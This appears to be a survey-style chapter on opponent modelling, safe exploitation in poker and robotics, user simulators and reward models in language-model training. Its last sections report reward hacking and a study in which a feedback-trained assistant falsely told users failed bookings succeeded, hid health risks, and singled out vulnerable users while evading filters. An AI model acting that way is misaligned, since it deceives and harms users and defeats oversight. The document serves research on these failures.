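This has the same form as the modified opponent, with $g$ in place of the free policy $\sigma'$. Johanson and Bowling proved that data biased response with confidence $n/(s+n)$ does as well as possible under the least favourable prior of strength $s$ or less. A designer therefore only has to choose a limit on the prior's strength, not a particular prior.

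The theorem covers priors that treat each information set independently. Under such a prior, a hundred folds in one situation provide no information about an almost identical one, which is cautious but wastes data. A type-based model does share information between situations, but it can become certain of a wrong type. *Consistent Opponent Modeling of Static Opponents in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) shows that this can happen even when the right strategy is an average of the types. In one example, the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, but the model settles on a strategy that plays rock only 20% of the time.

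### When the count is high but the model is wrong

Observation counts measure how precise an estimate is, not whether the data are representative. In real poker, players who fold don't show their cards. If an opponent facing a bet can only call or fold, the records with visible cards contain only calls, and a model fitted to them predicts that the opponent never folds. After 1,000 such records, the curved rule gives this model a confidence of 0.999.

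*Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026) proves that collecting more data of this kind only makes the estimate converge more tightly on the wrong value. The remedy is to play some hands so that any opponent who doesn't fold must eventually show its cards, then infer which hands it folds by subtraction. For example, if the opponent holds a weak hand half the time and shows a weak hand after calling in 15% of all hands, it calls with 30% of its weak hands and folds the other 70%.

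Another safeguard is to check the finished plan without relying on the model. The program in Li and Huang's *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) starts from an equilibrium strategy and looks for actions that the opponent clearly takes more or less often than an equilibrium player would. It builds a conservative model from these deviations and computes restricted responses at several confidence levels. It then calculates the most that any opponent could win against a new strategy, and plays that strategy only if the amount is within a fixed budget.

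The test consisted of 800 hands of Leduc hold'em against each of 24 flawed opponents, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. The gains come from the last fifth of the hands.

| Strategy | Average gain per hand | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Coin toss between equilibrium and best response to the model | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Best response to the opponent's real strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |

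The coin toss used the same kind of opponent model and gained slightly more, but at almost 14 times the permitted risk. Li and Huang also let an adversary compute a best response every time their program changed strategy. The program's worst expected loss was 0.063 chips per hand, while without the budget it lost an average of 1.79.

A wrong model can therefore reduce the gain but can't break the safety limit. This guarantee requires calculating the worst case exactly, which takes about three milliseconds in Leduc hold'em but is impractical in many larger games.

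### Limited lookahead and shorter rollouts

Restricted Nash response also needs the whole game in memory. Programs for larger games usually look a few moves ahead and estimate the value of the positions they reach. In *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2024) found that the usual way of keeping such a search safe fails against opponents who make mistakes. Their version tracks every path from the start of the game to the current position, along with the estimated value of branches leading elsewhere.

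In Leduc hold'em, this method gained more than twice as much as the best equilibrium strategy while remaining almost unexploitable. With $p = 0.5$, exploitability rarely reached a tenth of the gain, far below the theoretical limit. However, the search assumes that both players play optimally after the moves it examines. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) removes this assumption by giving the search several possible continuations to evaluate. In poker and Battleship, this change more than doubled the payoff against opponents who made mistakes beyond the search's depth limit.

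Agents that learn in simulation can use an unreliable model for fewer steps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts*, train an agent on simulated interactions, or *rollouts*, that each start from a recorded situation and continue for $k$ steps. A long rollout accumulates prediction errors, while a short one stays close to the situations that earlier policies reached. If $\epsilon_j$ is the error of the model of agent $j$, their method uses that model for

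$$n_j = \left\lfloor k\,\frac{\min_i \epsilon_i}{\epsilon_j}\right\rfloor$$

steps. With $k = 10$ and errors of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, the three models run for ten, five and two steps. Zhang and colleagues' limit on the harm from agent-model errors grows with the sum of $(n_j+1)\epsilon_j$, which falls from 3.85 if every model runs for ten steps to 1.75.

For the remaining steps, the learner asks the real agent what it would do in the simulated situation. In a cooperative navigation task, this produced smaller errors than using the models throughout, and the learner needed fewer interactions than when it always asked the real agents. The method requires agents that will answer such questions, which software teammates can do but poker opponents and passing drivers won't. The rule also compares the models only with one another, so if all of them are equally bad, it uses each one for the full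 ten steps.

### Staying close to human behaviour

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players form and break alliances while competing for territory. As in Overcooked, self-play can produce habits that people don't share, and a worst-case plan would give up the benefits of alliances. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, instead kept the agent's play close to a policy $\tau$ that imitates recorded human games. In a simplified form, the planner maximises

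$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \tau),$$

where $Q(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$ and the second term is a penalty that grows as $\pi$ departs from $\tau$. The solution is

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose people choose a safe move 90% of the time and a bold one 10% of the time, and the planner values them at 1 and 2. The planner then chooses the bold move 12% of the time with $\lambda = 4$, 23% with $\lambda = 1$, and 86% with $\lambda = 0.25$. If people never make a move, the planner never does either, however high it estimates the move's value to be. The penalty keeps the agent near situations that the human recordings cover. Developers of language models use a similar penalty.

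The planner uses the same approach to predict the other players, assuming that they pursue their own interests in roughly human ways. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants and no communication, two versions of the agent scored higher on average than every person who played more than two games. The method still depends on good recordings, because if the imitation policy gives too little probability to a common human reply, the penalty pushes the planner's predictions toward the same mistake.

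*Safe adaptation in multiagent competition* (Shen and How, 2022) uses a related penalty without human data. It fits a model to an opponent's recorded actions but keeps the model close to a group of policies that are hard to exploit. In the paper's simulated contests, two agents control different parts of one robot body and try to move it in opposite directions. The ego agent adapted to its opponent and remained hard for another opponent to exploit, even as that opponent kept training against it.

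### Falling back when predictions fail

An agent can also use its model while the predictions are accurate and return to a safer policy when they are not. Poker winnings are too noisy to show quickly that the predictions have failed. Results in limit hold'em have a standard deviation of about 6,000 millibets per game, and Johanson and Bowling note that it can therefore take more than a million games to establish a difference of 10 millibets per game.

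The program in *SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) monitors the opponent's actions instead. It starts from a fixed strategy and has a limited budget for departing from it during a session. It returns to the fixed strategy if the opponent's recent actions differ too much from its long-run behaviour, or if the budget runs out. Before each departure, it also estimates how useful that part of the budget would be later. With this estimate, it took 78% of the valuable later opportunities, up from 63%. In Leduc hold'em, it gained an average of 0.072 over the fixed strategy against weak opponents and lost 0.013 against the worst one.

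Returning to a safe policy is easy between poker hands but harder for a robot that is already moving towards somebody. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) therefore presents a controller, SLIDE, that plans for bad outcomes before the robot moves. SLIDE predicts several ways a person might respond to the robot's plan, then treats the person as an adversary who can choose any action within the range of the likely predictions. This range is much smaller than the range of physically possible actions.

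In the simulated test, a robot and a person reached for mugs and bottles on the same table. In the training data, the person switched to another kind of object if the robot seemed to be going for the same kind. Pandya and colleagues tested SLIDE with a stubborn person who never switched and an adversarial one who always went for the robot's apparent target. Each row covers 1,000 trials.

| Controller | Simulated person | Collision rate | Average time |
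|---|---|---|---|
| No safety control | Switches objects | 28.5% | 3.5 s |
| Prepares for any possible action | Switches objects | 1.4% | 2.6 s |
| SLIDE | Switches objects | 1.9% | 1.9 s |
| SLIDE | Stubborn | 1.8% | 2.0 s |
| SLIDE | Adversarial | 3.8% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE was faster than the worst-case controller, and the difference between 19 and 14 collisions could easily be due to chance. The stubborn person caused no more collisions than usual, probably because the range of predictions still included someone who kept going. Collisions doubled with the adversarial person, who did the opposite of what the training data showed.

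Pandya and colleagues suggest switching to the worst-case controller when predictions become poor, but they did not test this. They also did not report how that controller performs with the adversarial person, so it isn't clear how many collisions switching would prevent. Real people may behave differently from all three simulated ones.

A model may also be of little use against an adversary. In a simulated contest for food with limited visibility, Petran and Edelkamp (2027, *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*) found that predicting an opponent's destination helped against an unfamiliar food-seeking opponent but not against one that followed the learner around. An agent that stops relying on its model against such an opponent therefore loses little.

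### When caution costs too much

Worst-case planning suits two-player zero-sum games, where its only drawback is that it may not fully exploit weak opponents. In cooperation, the worst possible partner is a saboteur, and preparing for one can rule out every useful joint plan. In the merging example, if 99% of drivers yield, moving in saves 9.7 seconds on average, but a car that prepares for a driver who never yields will wait every time. The better safeguard here is to plan for a range of plausible drivers, as in SLIDE, or to penalize departures from normal human driving.

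Caution can also prevent the ego agent from collecting the data that would make caution unnecessary. Guo measures this in poker with *safe observation capacity*, the highest rate at which the ego agent can bring about a situation while risking at most $\rho$ chips per hand relative to its equilibrium guarantee. If the equilibrium strategy never reaches a situation, the capacity is zero at $\rho = 0$ and proportional to $\rho$ when $\rho$ is small, so halving a small $\rho$ doubles the number of hands needed to learn how the opponent behaves there.

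A program can sometimes guarantee itself a larger gain by using some of its permitted loss to gather information. Guo compared two programs that each played a million hands with $\rho = 0.5$ against an opponent that folded too often in the last betting round. One program played its usual strategy and learned only from public actions, which guaranteed it a gain of 0.485 chips per hand. The other used most of its hands for safe tests that revealed the opponent's cards, and its guaranteed gain was 0.692. With $\rho = 0.1$, the guaranteed gains fell to 0.174 and 0.271. These results assume that the opponent doesn't change its behaviour in response to the tests.

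Li and Huang's program often waited too long. Against 12 opponents with small errors spread across many decisions, it found enough evidence to exploit one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In a larger version of the game, three opponents made serious mistakes in a situation that rarely came up. A best response would have won at least 1.3 chips per hand from each, but after 800 hands the program was still playing its equilibrium strategy and gained nothing.

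A car that used data biased response to decide when to merge could get stuck. With no recorded merges, it would predict that no driver would yield, so it wouldn't attempt the merges that could correct that prediction. An engineer could let it try a merge in 1% of encounters, provided that each attempt is physically safe even if the other driver doesn't react. If nobody yielded, each attempt would delay the car by twenty seconds, an average of 0.2 seconds per encounter.

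The confidence rule determines how soon the car starts merging regularly. If every driver yields, the curved rule needs three test merges, or about 300 encounters, to predict a yield rate above two thirds even in the worst case. The linear rule needs seven, or about 700 encounters. But if only 55% of drivers really yield, three in a row will yield 17% of the time and seven in a row only 1.5% of the time, so the curved rule is much more likely to make the car start merging regularly when it should wait.

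## Simulated users and learned raters in language-model training

Companies that train chat assistants can't put a real person in every practice conversation, so they also train with models of people. A *user simulator* predicts what a person would write next. A *reward model* predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. The assistant is the ego agent in both cases. The other agent is the user in the first case and the *rater*, a person who judges answers, in the second.

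A user simulator predicts actions, like the earlier models of drivers, and its errors can build up from turn to turn. A reward model predicts a judgement, usually of a finished answer, so its errors directly affect the training objective rather than feeding back into the conversation. The merging car had a separate measure of success, seconds saved, so a wrong prediction about a driver eventually showed up as lost time. An assistant trained with a reward model has no such separate measure, so training can't reveal that a score is too high until somebody asks the raters again.

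### Testing assistants with simulated customers

In the benchmark τ-bench, an assistant handles requests to an airline or a shop, and a language model normally plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer instead, in the same 165 tasks with the same assistant, and compared the results with those of 31 simulators.

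The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It completed more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. At that rate, it fails about two fifths fewer tasks than it does with people.

The simulated customers also wrote differently:

| Measure | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
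| Messages that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |
| Names, order numbers and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8b) |

A person might open by asking for help with a return and give only a first name. A simulator often gives the full name, email address and order number immediately, so the assistant doesn't have to ask. People also complain more than simulators do when something goes wrong. Zhou and colleagues think these differences make the simulated test easier, which is plausible, but they didn't vary them one at a time. A low success rate doesn't show that a simulator is realistic either. The four simulators fine-tuned to imitate people all gave success rates below 63.6%, apparently because they followed the task instructions poorly.

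Simulators can also rate the assistant after the conversation. GPT-5.1 rated it 1.11 points more humanlike than people did, on a scale with only a few steps, but rated its task completion slightly lower. The benchmark's automatic check compares the final database with the expected one. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful. The gap between 63.6% and 77.8% therefore reflects database outcomes, not satisfaction.

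The participants were paid to act out written instructions, and a traveller whose own flight is at stake might behave differently from them. Better prompting may not be an easy fix. When Zhou and colleagues told one simulator to behave more like the people they had observed, some of its habits became more like those people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared 24 simulators with real users of a chatbot. They took 5,000 recorded conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and gave each simulator the same goals. A language model described how each user made requests, gave background and responded to answers. A program then sorted the descriptions into 500 groups and measured how differently real and simulated users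 were spread across them, with 0 meaning no difference.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, chosen at random for each conversation | 0.226 | 0.459 |

UserLM-8b had been trained on conversations from the same collection, which may have helped it. In coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely reproduced terse, businesslike users and produced too many greetings and thanks. Mixing two simulators helped a little if their behavior differed.

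Part of the gap may be policy-induced shift, because the simulators talked to Qwen3.5-122B while the recorded users had talked to older assistants. Real people might also have behaved differently with Qwen3.5-122B. The comparison between two groups of real users doesn't test this, because both groups come from the old recordings.

The two studies differ on which simulators are realistic. A model called humanlm-opinion was among the closest to real users in Mehri and colleagues' coding conversations, but it scored 46.9 out of 100 in customer service, far below the best simulator's 76.0. A developer would need to check a simulator against people doing the intended task.

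### Training assistants with simulated users

A user simulator that makes a test too easy could still be useful for training, so its value in training needs separate evidence. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning and changed only the simulator. Some copies trained with a language model instructed to role-play a user. Another trained with the same language model fine-tuned on real users' messages from about 270,000 conversations. Two other language models graded each training conversation, and their grades were the reward.

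The table gives average grades out of 100 when the assistants later talked to each kind of simulator.

| Simulator in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants seemed equally good when tested with the role-playing simulator, but were almost ten points apart when tested with the fine-tuned simulator. In a similar comparison, using a role-playing simulator that started from real opening messages, the gap widened as conversations got longer, as one would expect from compounding errors.

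Suh and colleagues then asked 283 people to write something with two assistants side by side and choose the better response at each turn. People preferred the assistant trained with role-playing to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, no detectable improvement. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with role-playing 57.3% of the time.

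The only role-playing simulator in the study with people was the simplest one, which made up the user's opening message, whereas the fine-tuned simulator started from real ones. On a benchmark of real users' requests, the assistant trained with the simplest version beat the untrained assistant 55.4% of the time. Using real opening messages raised this to 59.9%, and adding varied personalities raised it to 61.3%. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 68.4% of the time. Real openings therefore probably explain some, but not all, of the fine-tuned simulator's advantage in the study with people. The benchmark's requests come from the same source as the fine-tuning data, which may favour that simulator.

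Increasing the size of the simulator fine-tuned on human data from 14 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate on the benchmark to 75.0% and improved the simulator's predictions of real users' messages. Using larger role-playing models made no significant difference. More realistic simulators were also more useful for training, unlike in Jiang and colleagues' robot experiments, but three sizes of one model are weak evidence for a general rule.

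The fine-tuned simulator also has a coverage problem, because it was trained on people's conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the assistant's replies become less like those models' replies as training proceeds. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from a real conversation and simulating only the next few turns, or regularly recording people's conversations with the current assistant and refitting the simulator. However, short simulations would miss benefits that come later in the conversation, such as those of asking a clarifying question.

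### How a reward model misleads an assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually begins with an assistant $\pi_0$ that has already learned from examples. It writes two answers to each prompt $x$, and a rater picks one. The reward model $\hat R$ gives each answer a score, fitted so that

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\hat R(x,y_2)-\hat R(x,y_1)}}.$$

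If two answers are one point apart, the model predicts that a rater will choose the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change it.

A training algorithm then looks for a policy $\pi$ with high scores. Most developers subtract a penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat R(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

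The *KL divergence* is zero if the two policies are the same and grows as $\pi$ assigns more probability to answers that were rare under $\pi_0$. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The best policy is proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat R(x,y)/\beta}$, the same form as in the Diplomacy program that stayed close to human play.

In an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), an assistant gives one of three answers to a question, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 60% quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone, that only the third answer has, so the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The model ranks the two common answers correctly but gives its highest score to the rare one, which is the worst of the three and appears in only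 about 4% of the pairs that raters see.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Share of third answer | KL (nats) | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 3.05 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first the assistant mostly replaces the second answer with the first, which is an improvement. With a weaker penalty, it replaces the first answer with the third. The score keeps rising while quality falls, which researchers call *overoptimisation*. Training finds overrated answers in the same way that the planner's search finds overrated plans.

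### Measurements of overoptimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gave the classic measurements of overoptimisation, using models from the GPT-3 family. Because human ratings were too expensive for so many tests, a large reward model stood in for the raters. It labelled up to 90,000 comparisons for training smaller reward models and provided the "true" score after optimisation.

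They optimised by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n* sampling, in which the assistant writes $n$ answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true score closely followed

$$d\,(a_1 - b_1 d) \;\text{ for best-of-}n, \qquad d\,(a_2 - b_2\log d) \;\text{ for reinforcement learning},$$

with constants that depend on the reward model and its data. Under the first formula, the true score peaks at $d = a_1/(2b_1)$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance.

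Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of data. In their theory, the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. After $M$ comparisons, the gain within a KL limit of $K$ is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt. The reasoning is fairly simple. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the best of $n$ draws from a bell curve lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average. A KL limit well below $\log(pM)$ leaves some of the data's value unused, and a limit well above it invites overoptimisation.

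They tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The peak gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. If it were exactly proportional, this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only about 40%. The experiments rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but they don't firmly distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$, which fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model and slightly better when the labels were noisy.

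The rise and fall isn't inevitable. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly and does no harm. The harm depends on whether the model overrates the answers that optimisation favours.

### What the KL penalty cannot fix

The penalty limits how far the assistant moves but doesn't correct the reward model. In the example with three answers, no value of $\beta$ raises average quality above about 0.82, although always giving the first answer would achieve 0.9. Choosing a good $\beta$ also requires some measure of true quality, because the reward model's score is highest when the penalty is weakest.

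Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. For a given KL divergence, the true score was the same with or without the penalty, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning required a far larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a similar improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method may be wrong for another.

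The penalty also does not help with mistakes about common answers. If raters habitually prefer long answers and $\pi_0$ often writes them, the assistant can become long-winded without moving far from $\pi_0$.

A model's accuracy can fall sharply even when its reported KL divergence is tiny. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions had a logged KL of only 0.007 after 45 steps. Between steps 15 and 45, its reward rose while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, it got 141 of 320 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly.

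However, the logged number probably understates the change. A standard inequality limits the change in the accuracy of sampled answers to at most about six percentage points if the KL over whole answers is 0.007. The figure may instead be an average per token (a word or part of a word), in which case the KL over a 300-token answer would be about two nats. A developer who sets a KL limit needs to know whether the software reports KL per answer or per token.

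### Fixed, fresh and chosen comparisons

With a fixed comparison set, raters judge answers from $\pi_0$ once, and the developer trains against the resulting reward model for as long as seems safe. This is simple and cheap, but the data contain few of the answers the assistant will give after training has changed it substantially. The alternative is to collect new comparisons of the current assistant's answers, as in DAgger.

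Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this for four rounds with small language models, using a larger reward model as the rater. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. After one round, the true score fell below zero once the assistant had moved far enough from $\pi_0$. After four rounds, each restarting from $\pi_0$, the true score stayed positive at the same distance.

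This held even when the reward model trained only on the latest comparisons, so the benefit didn't depend on having more data. Pooling all four rounds worked best. A sample from all four rounds, no bigger than one round, did only slightly better than the latest round alone, which suggests that pooling helped mainly by adding data.

Fresh comparisons did not eliminate overoptimisation, and improvements levelled off after about three rounds. Restarting each round of training from $\pi_0$ was the most reliable choice, while an assistant that continued from an overoptimised version often failed to recover, even with a better reward model.

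Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, went further and updated both the reward model and the assistant after every 64 comparisons. They also kept several versions of the final scoring layer and used the disagreement among them, as a measure of uncertainty, to help choose which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their assistant matched one trained on 200,000 comparisons from a fixed set.

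The tenfold saving is for the whole method, so it doesn't show how much choosing the pairs contributed. The paper's larger figure, a thousandfold saving with a million comparisons, is an extrapolation. Frequent updates caused earlier versions of such training to collapse after improving for a while. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small constant to each training signal.

Uncertainty alone is a poor guide to choosing pairs, because raters could spend their time on strange answers the assistant will never give. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, instead direct comparisons at the differences in reward that matter most for improving the policy, which resembles choosing by the value of information. They prove guarantees for their method in a simplified setting.

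Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on preferred and rejected answers, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Overoptimisation can still occur, and according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), it can begin before training has gone through the data once.

Training on a model's own fresh answers usually helps DPO, but not always. In *CroCo* (2026), which trained models in several languages, a model's own answers improved it in 10 of 14 settings, while another model's answers gave gains of at most 1.7 points and often none. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that Phi-2, a small model, got worse when trained on its own answers and better when trained on other models' answers. The paper argues that the quality and diversity of the answers matter as well as their source. If both answers in a pair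 are poor, learning which is better may not teach the model much.

Gao, Aouad, Wolf, Asghari and their colleagues used larger models in place of human raters in all these measurements. This makes the true score easy to compute, but it leaves out people's inconsistency and any change in how they judge. The value of fresh comparisons could be higher or lower with human raters.

### Feedback that rewards influencing people

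New comparisons from raters can correct a reward model that mispredicts their judgements, but they don't help if the raters themselves reward bad behaviour. An assistant may then get more reward by steering people, in the sense discussed under performative prediction.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They collected new conversations with the latest version of the model in each round, so the data were always on-policy. The model almost always behaved well at first, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

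In one test, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the assistant learned to report that the booking had gone through or to talk them out of the trip. In another test, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience at first and gave better ratings afterwards, so the assistant learned to leave out the risks and encourage them. The assistant had learned to change what its raters did in order to get better ratings from them later. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the second test is unrealistic.

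They also simulated conversations about personal problems in which only 2% of users rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful habits. The assistant learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character, such as being gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It encouraged the habits in these users and continued to give everyone else sound advice.

Such behaviour is hard to detect from averages. Suppose an assistant used to give a harmful reply once in a thousand times and now always gives it to the 2% of users who are vulnerable. The divergence from its earlier behaviour is 6.9 nats for those users but only 0.14 nats averaged over all users. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

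Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the assistant's results on safety tests but reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Filtering out problematic conversations with another language model worked better in some settings, but in others the assistant learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed. The manipulative assistants often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

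Williams and colleagues built the vulnerability into their simulated users, so their experiment can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. It does show that a model can learn during training to find a small group of users who do. They expect stronger training methods to make the manipulation more effective, because the problem comes from the feedback, not the algorithm.
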